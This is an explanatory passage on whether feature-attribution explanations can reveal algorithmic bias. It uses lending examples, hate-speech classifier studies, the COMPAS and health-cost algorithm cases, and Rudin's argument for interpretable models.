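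In another of their experiments, explanations helped people repair a model. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" scored 94% on held-out posts, partly by relying on header words such as "Posting". On a new set of web pages it scored only 57.3%. A version without many of these words did worse on the posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Crowd workers with no machine-learning expertise could usually tell from explanations which version would work better in practice. Others improved the faulty version by marking irrelevant words for deletion, each spending under four minutes per round.

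These cases exposed faulty patterns rather than unequal treatment of groups of people. Everyone agrees that snow is not part of a wolf, so a heatmap that highlights the snow is enough to show the fault. Fairness cases are often less clear, such as when a credit model relies on income and one group earns less. The asthma case is the closest to a fairness case because the error would have harmed an identifiable group, but doctors could settle it with medical knowledge.

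### Dividing up an approval gap

Discrimination is usually a pattern across many applicants, but an explanation of one refusal covers only one of them. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick proposed measures of each input's influence for use in transparency reports on decisions such as credit. Later work uses the same mathematics to measure each input's influence on the gap between groups.

The simplest version uses ordinary SHAP values. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide in SHAP's documentation, averages each input's attributions within each group and subtracts one average from the other. Each person's attributions add up to that person's score, so the differences add up to the gap in average scores. For the first lender, the attributions for membership average +5 in group A and −5 in group B, while those for the underlying score average zero in both, so membership accounts for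 the whole 10-point gap.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, go a step further and make the approval gap the quantity that the Shapley formula divides:

sum of all inputs' shares = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

The method attributes the first lender's full 20-percentage-point gap to membership and the second lender's full gap to the underlying score. It splits the third lender's gap of zero into +20 points from membership and −20 from the underlying score, revealing a penalty that equal approval rates had hidden.

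Begley and colleagues tried the method on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They calculated how much each input contributed to the model's accuracy and to the gap between men and women. Marital status contributed most to accuracy but also a great deal to the gap, so a developer can weigh both effects before removing it.

Begley and colleagues also retrained the model to suppress the influence of sex. The share of the gap attributed to sex fell to zero, but the shares for marital status and relationship rose, and the new model made the same prediction as the old one in more than 98% of cases. The total gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Nobody can shrink the total by manipulating individual shares, which the researchers count as a strength, but the total is the demographic parity gap, which can be measured with an outcome test and no explanation.

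*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) argues that the sign of a feature's contribution can help regulators choose a remedy. Suppose income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing its role narrows the gap only by making both groups worse off. If marital status raises men's acceptance and lowers women's, reducing its role helps women. A regulator who wants to narrow the gap without hurting the disadvantaged group would prefer to reduce the role of marital status.

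Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied five related rules for dividing the gap to the same census data. Under most of the rules, age and weekly hours penalised women, while marital status penalised men. The marital status result seems to conflict with Begley and colleagues' finding that marital status was a major source of the gap. The papers used different models and methods, so they need not contradict each other, but a developer deciding what to change could draw opposite conclusions from them.

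*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) identifies a more basic limitation: dividing a gap among inputs ignores causal links between them. If caring for children reduces women's working hours, attributing part of the gap to "hours" identifies the model input involved but not childcare as the underlying cause.

### A test on hate-speech detection

Most of these examples are constructed, or became well known because the explanation worked. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Such a model is biased if it reacts to the mention of a group rather than to abuse. They tested 16 variants of explanation methods on five language models, using comments that mentioned groups defined by race, gender or religion. They trained two of the models for the task and gave the other three instructions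 in plain words.

To measure bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the model's confidence in its label changed. They called this change individual unfairness and checked whether it was higher when an explanation gave the group words more weight. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

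The table gives results on race for BERT, one of the trained models, and Qwen3-4B, one of the instructed ones. The last column comes from a small study of human auditors. Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in output. Attention uses the weights the network places on words. Input × gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Kernel SHAP approximates SHAP for any model.

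| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B | Human auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size of effect only | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Input × gradient, size only | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Input × gradient, with direction | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations can detect biased predictions, and their results support this for the best methods. When they ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by their scores from one gradient-based method, the higher-scoring half had an average unfairness of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers worked much worse. It flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less biased on average than the ones it didn't flag.

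But the choice of method matters a lot, and Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP the researchers tested, was among the weakest. A method's fidelity score also did not predict how well it found bias. The task suits explanations unusually well because the researchers knew in advance which words to watch. For gender, a shorter list of only pronouns worked nearly as well, but anyone with such a list can also swap the words and measure the unfairness directly.

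Measuring individual unfairness directly on a small sample of comments worked better than using explanations to choose the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained model and four of each instructed one, most of them adjusted to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by this direct measurement and, separately, by how heavily the explanations weighted group words. For the instructed models, the direct measurement reproduced the final fairness ranking perfectly. No explanation method consistently matched it, and many took more computation. One likely reason is that adjusting a model changes how attributions spread across words, which makes comparisons between models less reliable than comparisons within one.

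Explanations did better as a training tool. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words:

total loss = task loss + α × average attribution to group words

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Training with the penalty consistently narrowed the differences between groups in how often the model missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. Results on other fairness measures varied with the method and the type of bias. After this training, some explanation methods, particularly occlusion, could still detect bias, but attention became much less useful.

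A follow-up comparison on race bias tested the penalty against an older technique, which trains the model on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped. One version of the penalty left an average unfairness of about 1.47 percentage points, and the swapped copies left about 0.55. Using both reduced it to 0.001. However, the comparison includes no accuracy figures, and a model that labelled every comment the same way would also score close to zero.

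In the human-auditing test, six annotators read 48 comments about race that the models had labelled correctly. They used explanations to rate how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings tracked the measured unfairness moderately well when the explanations came from occlusion or attention. They found the size-only version of input × gradient the easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them find bias. Nobody rated the predictions without an explanation, so the test compares the methods but doesn't measure how much any of them improved on unaided judgement.

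## The case for testing outcomes instead

In the hate-speech experiments, measuring how models treated different groups was a better way to choose the fairest one than comparing their explanations. Deck and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a fairness audit doesn't need explanations at all. An auditor can compare refusal rates using only a list of decisions and each applicant's group, even in a case like the bank whose supplier reveals nothing about its model, and doesn't have to guess in advance which inputs matter. Some bias-audit laws require such figures.

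### Two lenders with a cutoff of 70

A feature attribution can point to the wrong lender even when it describes the model accurately. For example, two lenders might each approve anyone with a final score of at least 70. The applicants form two groups of equal size, with underlying scores spread evenly from 50 to 100 in group A and from 40 to 90 in group B.

The first lender's model does not take group membership as an input, so membership has an attribution of zero for every applicant. The lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, as did the earlier lender that made no deduction.

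The second lender's model adds 10 points for everyone in group B. Group B's final scores therefore also run from 50 to 100, and the lender approves 60% of each group. The SHAP values are the same as for the 10-point deduction but with the signs reversed, so group membership contributes −5 to each group A applicant's score and +5 to each group B applicant's score.

An auditor looking for a zero attribution for group membership would clear the first lender and question the second, but only the second has equal approval rates across groups. A low attribution is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity.

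These attributions come from a common way of computing SHAP, which ignores correlations between inputs. If an analyst added group membership to the first lender's inputs with a weight of zero, a version that accounts for correlations would attribute −2.5 to membership for everyone in group B, because knowing that someone is in group B lowers their expected score. That attribution would be a sign of the gap, but the analyst could no longer tell from it whether the model uses membership.

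### Why a low attribution proves little

Deck and colleagues give two technical reasons for this mismatch. One is redundant encoding, in which other inputs together reveal the protected attribute. Suppose a lender records 11 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Each fact is true of 70% of group B and 30% of group A, and the facts are independent within each group. Any single fact identifies an applicant's group correctly 70% of the time, but a majority vote of all 11 is correct 92% of the time. A model can therefore treat the groups differently even though each input has only a small attribution and none looks like a strong proxy.

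The other reason is that base rates can differ, which means the outcome a model predicts is more common in one group. If the underlying scores at the two lenders accurately measure ability to repay, group B repays less often on average. Any lender that applies one cutoff to those scores will approve fewer people from group B, unless it approves everyone or no one. To reach parity, it has to take group membership into account somehow, as the second lender does.

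The moral objection is that an auditor who treats a low attribution as proof of fairness assumes that ignoring group membership is fair. This idea is known as fairness through unawareness, and Pi also compares the auditor's reasoning to it. Deck and colleagues, drawing on work by Binns, argue that the idea relies on the assumption that differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. If group B's scores are low because employers have discriminated against its members, a model that ignores membership passes the disadvantage on. If the scores understate how reliably group B repays, the second lender's 10 points may correct a bad measurement.

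Demographic parity rests on a moral assumption too, that the groups ought to have equal approval rates. An auditor who switches from examining attributions to testing outcomes by this measure still has to defend that assumption.

Companies can also use explanations to mislead people deliberately. Deck and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered models so that the attribution to sensitive inputs fell while the disparity in outcomes grew. They also cite a formal proof that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't detect whether it is false. Another study they discuss found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. A bank could also falsify its approval figures, but an auditor can check them against the loans it made.

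### The argument in lending law

Lending law has traditionally focused on what goes into a decision. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) explains that when the main US statutes appeared about fifty years ago, people usually applied for loans in person, and early regulation was meant to limit individual loan officers' discretion. It makes sense to tell an officer who may be prejudiced not to consider race.

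Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that excluding inputs cannot make a machine-learning algorithm non-discriminatory. Removing the protected attribute leaves its proxies in place and can widen the gap between groups. Removing the proxies as well would require identifying them, and Oxford Law Blogs' *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020) states that there is no reliable way to do so. Gillis also objects to regulators limiting lenders to a short list of approved inputs, because this makes predictions less accurate and may keep out historically excluded people who would look creditworthy on newer kinds of data.

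Gillis proposes that regulators test the prices an algorithm produces, including by comparing borrowers in similar situations. *Big Data and Discrimination* describes how to do this before anyone gets a loan. The regulator runs each lender's pricing rule in a controlled environment and compares the results. This is impossible with a human loan officer, who hasn't yet made the decisions to be tested.

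Gillis supports the argument with a hypothetical lender built from real mortgage applications in the Boston area and simulated default rates. The exercise can show that excluding an input sometimes backfires, but not how often this happens at real lenders.

Some legal scholars still want to test inputs, but with statistics instead of explanations. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose such a test in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*. It is meant to stop a model from systematically penalising members of a protected group who are otherwise qualified. The test could catch a bad proxy before the bank uses it, but it requires agreement on what counts as qualified, which is often the point in dispute.

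### COMPAS and the choice of error rate

Two of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias were discovered by comparing groups. One involves COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, derived the scores from 137 questions and treated the calculations as proprietary. According to the AI Incident Database, race is not one of the 137 variables, so an accurate account of how much each variable contributed to a score would have shown zero for race.

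ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the news organisation's 2016 test. Reporters got scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. They compared errors for 7,214 defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
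|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was calibrated (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). Calibration means that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their group. The third row roughly fits that description.

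Two groups of researchers then showed that no score can have both equal error rates and calibration when base rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. The reason is a matter of arithmetic:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose COMPAS had matched its overall figures in both groups, so that 61% of the defendants it rated higher-risk reoffended and the false negative rate was 37.4%. The false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in reoffending rates alone would therefore produce about three-quarters of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

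Different base rates explain the gap in error rates but don't justify it. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labeled, while a judge has good reason to want a score of 8 to mean the same thing for everyone. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests. If the police watch one group more closely, its members are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and a calibrated score will reproduce that difference.

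*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the third row of the table, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Explaining a substitute model could have been misleading. Alikhademi and colleagues found a strong effect of race in these data using a model they had trained themselves with race as an input, so their finding applies to that model and not to COMPAS.

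### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The other case is in medicine, where many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs enter programmes that give them extra attention. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th.

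The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. To see how this affected enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

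This algorithm did not use race either. The bias arose because its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust within health care.

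A feature attribution would have divided the predicted cost among diagnoses, medications and past bills. These are all sensible predictors of cost, so the list would not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict. An outcome test that checked the predictions against cost would also have missed the bias, because Black and white patients at the median score went on to cost nearly the same ($5,147 and $4,995). The researchers found the bias by checking the score against patients' health.

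They could also identify the cause, which outsiders can rarely do, because they had the algorithm's inputs and outputs and knew what it predicted. Without this kind of access, they say, researchers can document disparities but only guess at the mechanism. Identifying the cause required data and documentation, not an explanation method.

To test whether the choice of target caused the bias, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination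 of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

### What outcome tests need

An outcome test requires data on who belongs to which group. ProPublica had the sheriff's racial classifications, and the hospital had patients' own reports of their race. A bank that doesn't record ethnicity can't calculate a ratio between ethnic groups, but it can still use an explanation to spot a suspicious reliance on postcode.

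Gillis notes that a lender observes defaults only among people who received loans. A bank can compare approval rates for all applicants, but it can't observe which refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't check equalized odds without making assumptions about them.

Small groups are another difficulty, especially when an auditor looks at combinations such as older women from one ethnic minority. A standard test divides the gap by its standard error:

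z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ]

where r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. For rates of 60% and 40%, z is about 1.3 with 20 applicants in each group and about 2.0 with 50. Statisticians usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out chance, so even a 20-point gap needs around 50 applicants per group. Ferrara proposes a test of this kind for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones, along with a statement of the smallest gap that the data could reveal.

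The choice of metric can determine the result, as it did in both cases above. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* adds another possible metric for lending, based on profit. A firm that can choose among several metrics may report the one that makes it look best, so an auditor should choose the metric before seeing the results.

Auditors can also adjust a comparison for inputs they consider legitimate. Ferrara describes a method for rankings that removes the influence of those inputs and then checks whether the ranking still depends on group membership. At the two lenders, an auditor who compared only applicants with equal underlying scores would find no difference at the first and an advantage for group B at the second, which matches the attributions. The attributions and the raw approval rates therefore differ partly because they reflect different ideas of fairness, and an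 auditor can apply either idea using outcomes alone.

### Unfair reasoning behind fair results

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that outcome tests have a more fundamental limitation, because a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still be "profoundly unfair" in its reasoning. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group, and both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income.

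A small model shows how far this can go. Code income and debts as +1 if high and −1 if low, and let the lender approve anyone with a score above zero. It scores the groups by different rules:

Group A: 2 × income − debts

Group B: income − 2 × debts

| Applicant | Score in A | Score in B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debts | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| High income, high debts | 1 | −1 | 50% |
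| Low income, low debts | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Low income, high debts | −3 | −3 | 10% |

If the four types are equally common in both groups, the lender approves half of each group. In each group, it approves 70% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, and 70% of its borrowers repay. The model therefore passes demographic parity, equalized odds and the comparison that Northpointe relied on. Yet half of all applicants would have received the opposite decision if they had been in the other group. Ferrara describes the same problem, in which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, and the two biases cancel out.

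Popoola and Sheppard are right about tests that compare group averages, but their claim about every standard criterion is too broad. Their own list includes individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar results, and this model fails it. An auditor who can run the model could take an applicant with a high income and high debts, change only the group, and see the decision reverse. This outcome test needs no more access than LIME does. If changing only the group never changed a model's score for any possible applicant, its inputs and outputs would contain no evidence of a different rule for each group.

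Swapping an applicant's group membership works only when it is an input to the model. If the model relies on proxies, the auditor has to decide what else would be different about the applicant. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that an experimenter can easily change the name on a profile but few other aspects of ethnicity, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. Explanation methods have the same difficulty, since measuring unfair reasoning requires assumptions about causes, as Popoola and Sheppard concede.

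Different rules can matter even when the decision is the same. In both groups, the lender refuses applicants with low incomes and high debts, who each score −3. To reach the cutoff by earning more, such an applicant would need to raise her income by 1.5 units on the scale used here if she is in group A, and by 3 if she is in group B. Approval rates don't show this difference. Deck and colleagues cite research that measures it by comparing how much people in each group would have to change to get a different result.

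For Popoola and Sheppard, explanations are fair if people who are alike in every relevant input receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group:

P(E | relevant inputs, group A) = P(E | relevant inputs, group B)

Somebody still has to decide which inputs are relevant. *Beyond Demographic Parity* describes a method that drops this requirement, but it has a different problem. The method trains a second model to guess each person's group from the attributions alone, and treats success above chance as evidence of unequal treatment. At the first lender with a cutoff of 70, such a model could guess correctly 60% of the time, because only group B has scores below 50 and only group A has scores above 90. The method would therefore flag a lender that applies a single rule to everyone. This may be intended, since Ferrara's definition of equal treatment also rules out indirect dependence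 on group membership, but it raises the question of base rates again.

The explanation method can also cause differences between explanations. Popoola and Sheppard note that LIME and SHAP may approximate a model less accurately for minority groups with sparse data, which can make an unbiased model look unfair.

They also concede that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. These methods work by querying a model, and a developer can build one that behaves fairly on those queries and unfairly on real applicants. Such a model could also pass an outcome test that used invented applicants. It would be less likely to pass a check of the bank's actual decisions if the auditor compared similar applicants as well as group averages.

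## The case for models that can be read directly

The lender that scored each group by a different rule passed three tests of its outcomes, but anyone who read its two formulas would have noticed the difference at once. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards.

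### A perfect explanation would replace the model

Suppose a bank explains its opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could lend on the simple model alone. If it is imperfect, some explanations are wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. In Rudin's example, the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, so it is wrong 10% of the time.

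This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A counterfactual explanation only describes a change that would have altered a particular decision. It can be true that another $5,000 of income would have reversed a loan refusal, but the bank couldn't run its lending on that fact alone. Rudin objects to partial explanations because they leave out too much. In one of her examples, a heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as a heatmap of the evidence that it shows a flute. The heatmaps mark which parts of the image matter but not how the network uses them.

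A readable model also makes it easier to add outside information. COMPAS, the reoffending score, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would if they could see the formula.

### Where honest explanations go wrong

Low fidelity is the simplest failure. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, researchers often measure fidelity as

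fidelity = cases where the explanation model and the original agree / all cases

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity, or how often an explanation matches the model's decision, on four datasets covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Methods that explain one case at a time had overall fidelity above 85%. At 85%, a bank with 10,000 applicants would have explanations that didn't match the model's decision for 1,500 of them.

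An explanation model can match every output of the original model and still use different features. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in her data. An imitation that used race instead might predict nearly the same arrests. It would then give "you are black" as the explanation for a prediction, even though the original model never used race. Rudin would call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

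Two methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, especially when inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender's model starts from an average score, adds 10 points for each unit of income above the average and subtracts 2 for each unit of existing credit limit above it. The units are standard deviations, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one unit below average on both scores 8 points below average. The two versions of SHAP divide those 8 points differently:

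| Version of SHAP | Income | Credit limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the correlation | −10 | +2 | −8 |
| Accounts for the correlation | −5.2 | −2.8 | −8 |

The second row takes into account that a low credit limit usually goes with a low income. When only this limit is known, the expected income is 0.8 units below average, so the expected score is −8 + 2 = −6 relative to the average. When only this income is known, the expected score is −10 + 1.6 = −8.4. Revealing the limit first changes the expected score by −6, and revealing it second changes it by +0.4, from −8.4 to −8. The average of these two changes is −2.8.

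The applicant would conclude from the first row that her low limit helped her, and from the second that it hurt her. Both calculations are correct. The first describes how the model uses the limit, while the second also reflects what the limit suggests about her income. If she wants to know whether to ask for a higher limit, she needs the first, because raising the limit alone would lower her score.

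Disagreements like this are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods in 15 pairs. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a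 correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that rank individual pixels were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would remove some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

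Explanations can also be less faithful for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues measured this gap by subtracting the lowest group fidelity from the overall fidelity. The table shows their results for LIME, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Gap for logistic regression | Gap for neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
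| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Most of the gaps are small, but the one for the neural network on bar exams is very large, and an overall fidelity figure would not show it. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the model's inputs, but gaps appeared when the researchers restricted it to fewer, as analysts often do to keep explanations short. Retraining LIME to give more weight to the cases it got wrong reduced but did not eliminate the gaps for three of the four neural networks.

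These gaps matter to anyone who judges a model's fairness from an imitation of it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

approval gap in the imitation = approval gap in the model + (average error for A − average error for B)

where the average error is the imitation's approval rate for a group minus the model's. Say the bank's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the imitation approves 58% and 48%. The errors are −2 and +8 points, so the imitation has a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Its ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the real model's ratio of 0.67 fails. If the groups are equal in size and all the errors within each group go the same way, the imitation's overall fidelity is 95%.

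### What queries cannot prove

People can also design explanations to hide discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that post hoc methods cannot certify fair reasoning, because a method that can only query a model depends entirely on the outputs for the inputs it tries. Two models that give the same outputs for those inputs will get the same explanations, even if one treats groups differently on other inputs, so an explanation that shows no bias could come from either model.

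The conclusion is right for most real models, but it holds only if some inputs remain untested. The lender with two formulas had four types of applicant in two groups, so eight queries would reveal everything it does. With 30 yes-or-no items, there are more than a billion possible applicants. The limit also applies only to proving fairness. A single pair of applicants who differ only in their group and get different scores proves that the model uses group membership.

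Popoola and Sheppard set five requirements for fair explanations: similar people get similar explanations, changing only a person's group leaves the explanation unchanged, explanations follow the same overall pattern in each group, acting on them takes each group the same effort, and each group can understand them equally well. They judge that points scores and other readable models can fully meet the first four and partly meet the last, while LIME and SHAP cannot fully meet any. Their assessment describes what a designer could achieve with a points score, and a bank can still write an unfair one. An auditor also has to recompute a sample of real decisions to confirm that the bank uses the points table it published.

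### Age, race and the secret formula of COMPAS

ProPublica compared error rates between Black and white defendants and also ran a regression to predict COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and other facts. Race was a strong predictor even with the other inputs included, which ProPublica took as further evidence of bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the regression was flawed because it assumed that scores fall linearly with age.

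The company's documentation also describes a straight line. If that were correct, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record, would lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted them and found a curve. The lowest score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

A straight line fitted to a curve like this gives the youngest people scores that are too low. The Black defendants had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for the white defendants. A regression could therefore attribute to race some of the points people received for being young.

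Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to the inputs hardly helped. With their most accurate method, the typical error fell from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

A rule that uses only age, predicting an arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, had a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, but a simple rule based on age and prior offences had gaps just as large. These results help explain the unequal errors that ProPublica found, but they don't justify them.

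Like other attempts to explain an opaque model from outside, the reanalysis can't be confirmed without access to the model. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and they say only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. The best evidence the case offers for readable models is that two teams studied the same formula and disagreed about whether it depends on race, when the company could have settled the question by publishing the formula.

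Secrecy also makes individual mistakes harder to correct. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score, because he didn't have the formula.

Long forms make such mistakes more likely. Rudin points out that if people make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one (73% if errors are independent). But equivant, the company behind COMPAS, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different article, that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score. By Rudin and colleagues' count, the general score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages, so at the same error rate about a quarter of cases would contain an error.

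### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of prior offences. One of her examples is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in the Florida data:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
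2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS and makes similar numbers of each kind of error. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

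where λ sets the price of complexity. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. Older methods can produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

In a similar example from lending, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in 2018 in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, and won a prize. She reports that the readable and opaque models performed equally well. She also argues that when many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple. This makes a good readable model more likely elsewhere too, but doesn't guarantee one.

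Rudin builds such models professionally, and her comparisons date from 2019 or earlier. They mostly use data in tables, and a short rule list can't interpret a scan or a doctor's notes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems are too complex for simple models. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

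For images, Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training examples, such as a bird's head with the head of a known sparrow. These were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. They are readable in a looser sense than a points table, because they also learn what counts as similar, which no one can check by hand.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* accepts that black boxes can represent more complex patterns when data are plentiful, but still calls their superior performance a myth. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that the tensions between fairness, accuracy and explainability are deep and that better engineering alone won't remove them. A bank can't learn from either position how much accuracy it would lose on its own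 data by choosing a readable model. The readable model may be just as accurate as the opaque one, but if it is one percentage point less accurate, the bank would make 1,000 more wrong decisions for every 100,000 applications.

One of Rudin's policy proposals would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. She concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies have little reason to sell a formula anyone can copy.

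### Readable models can still be unfair

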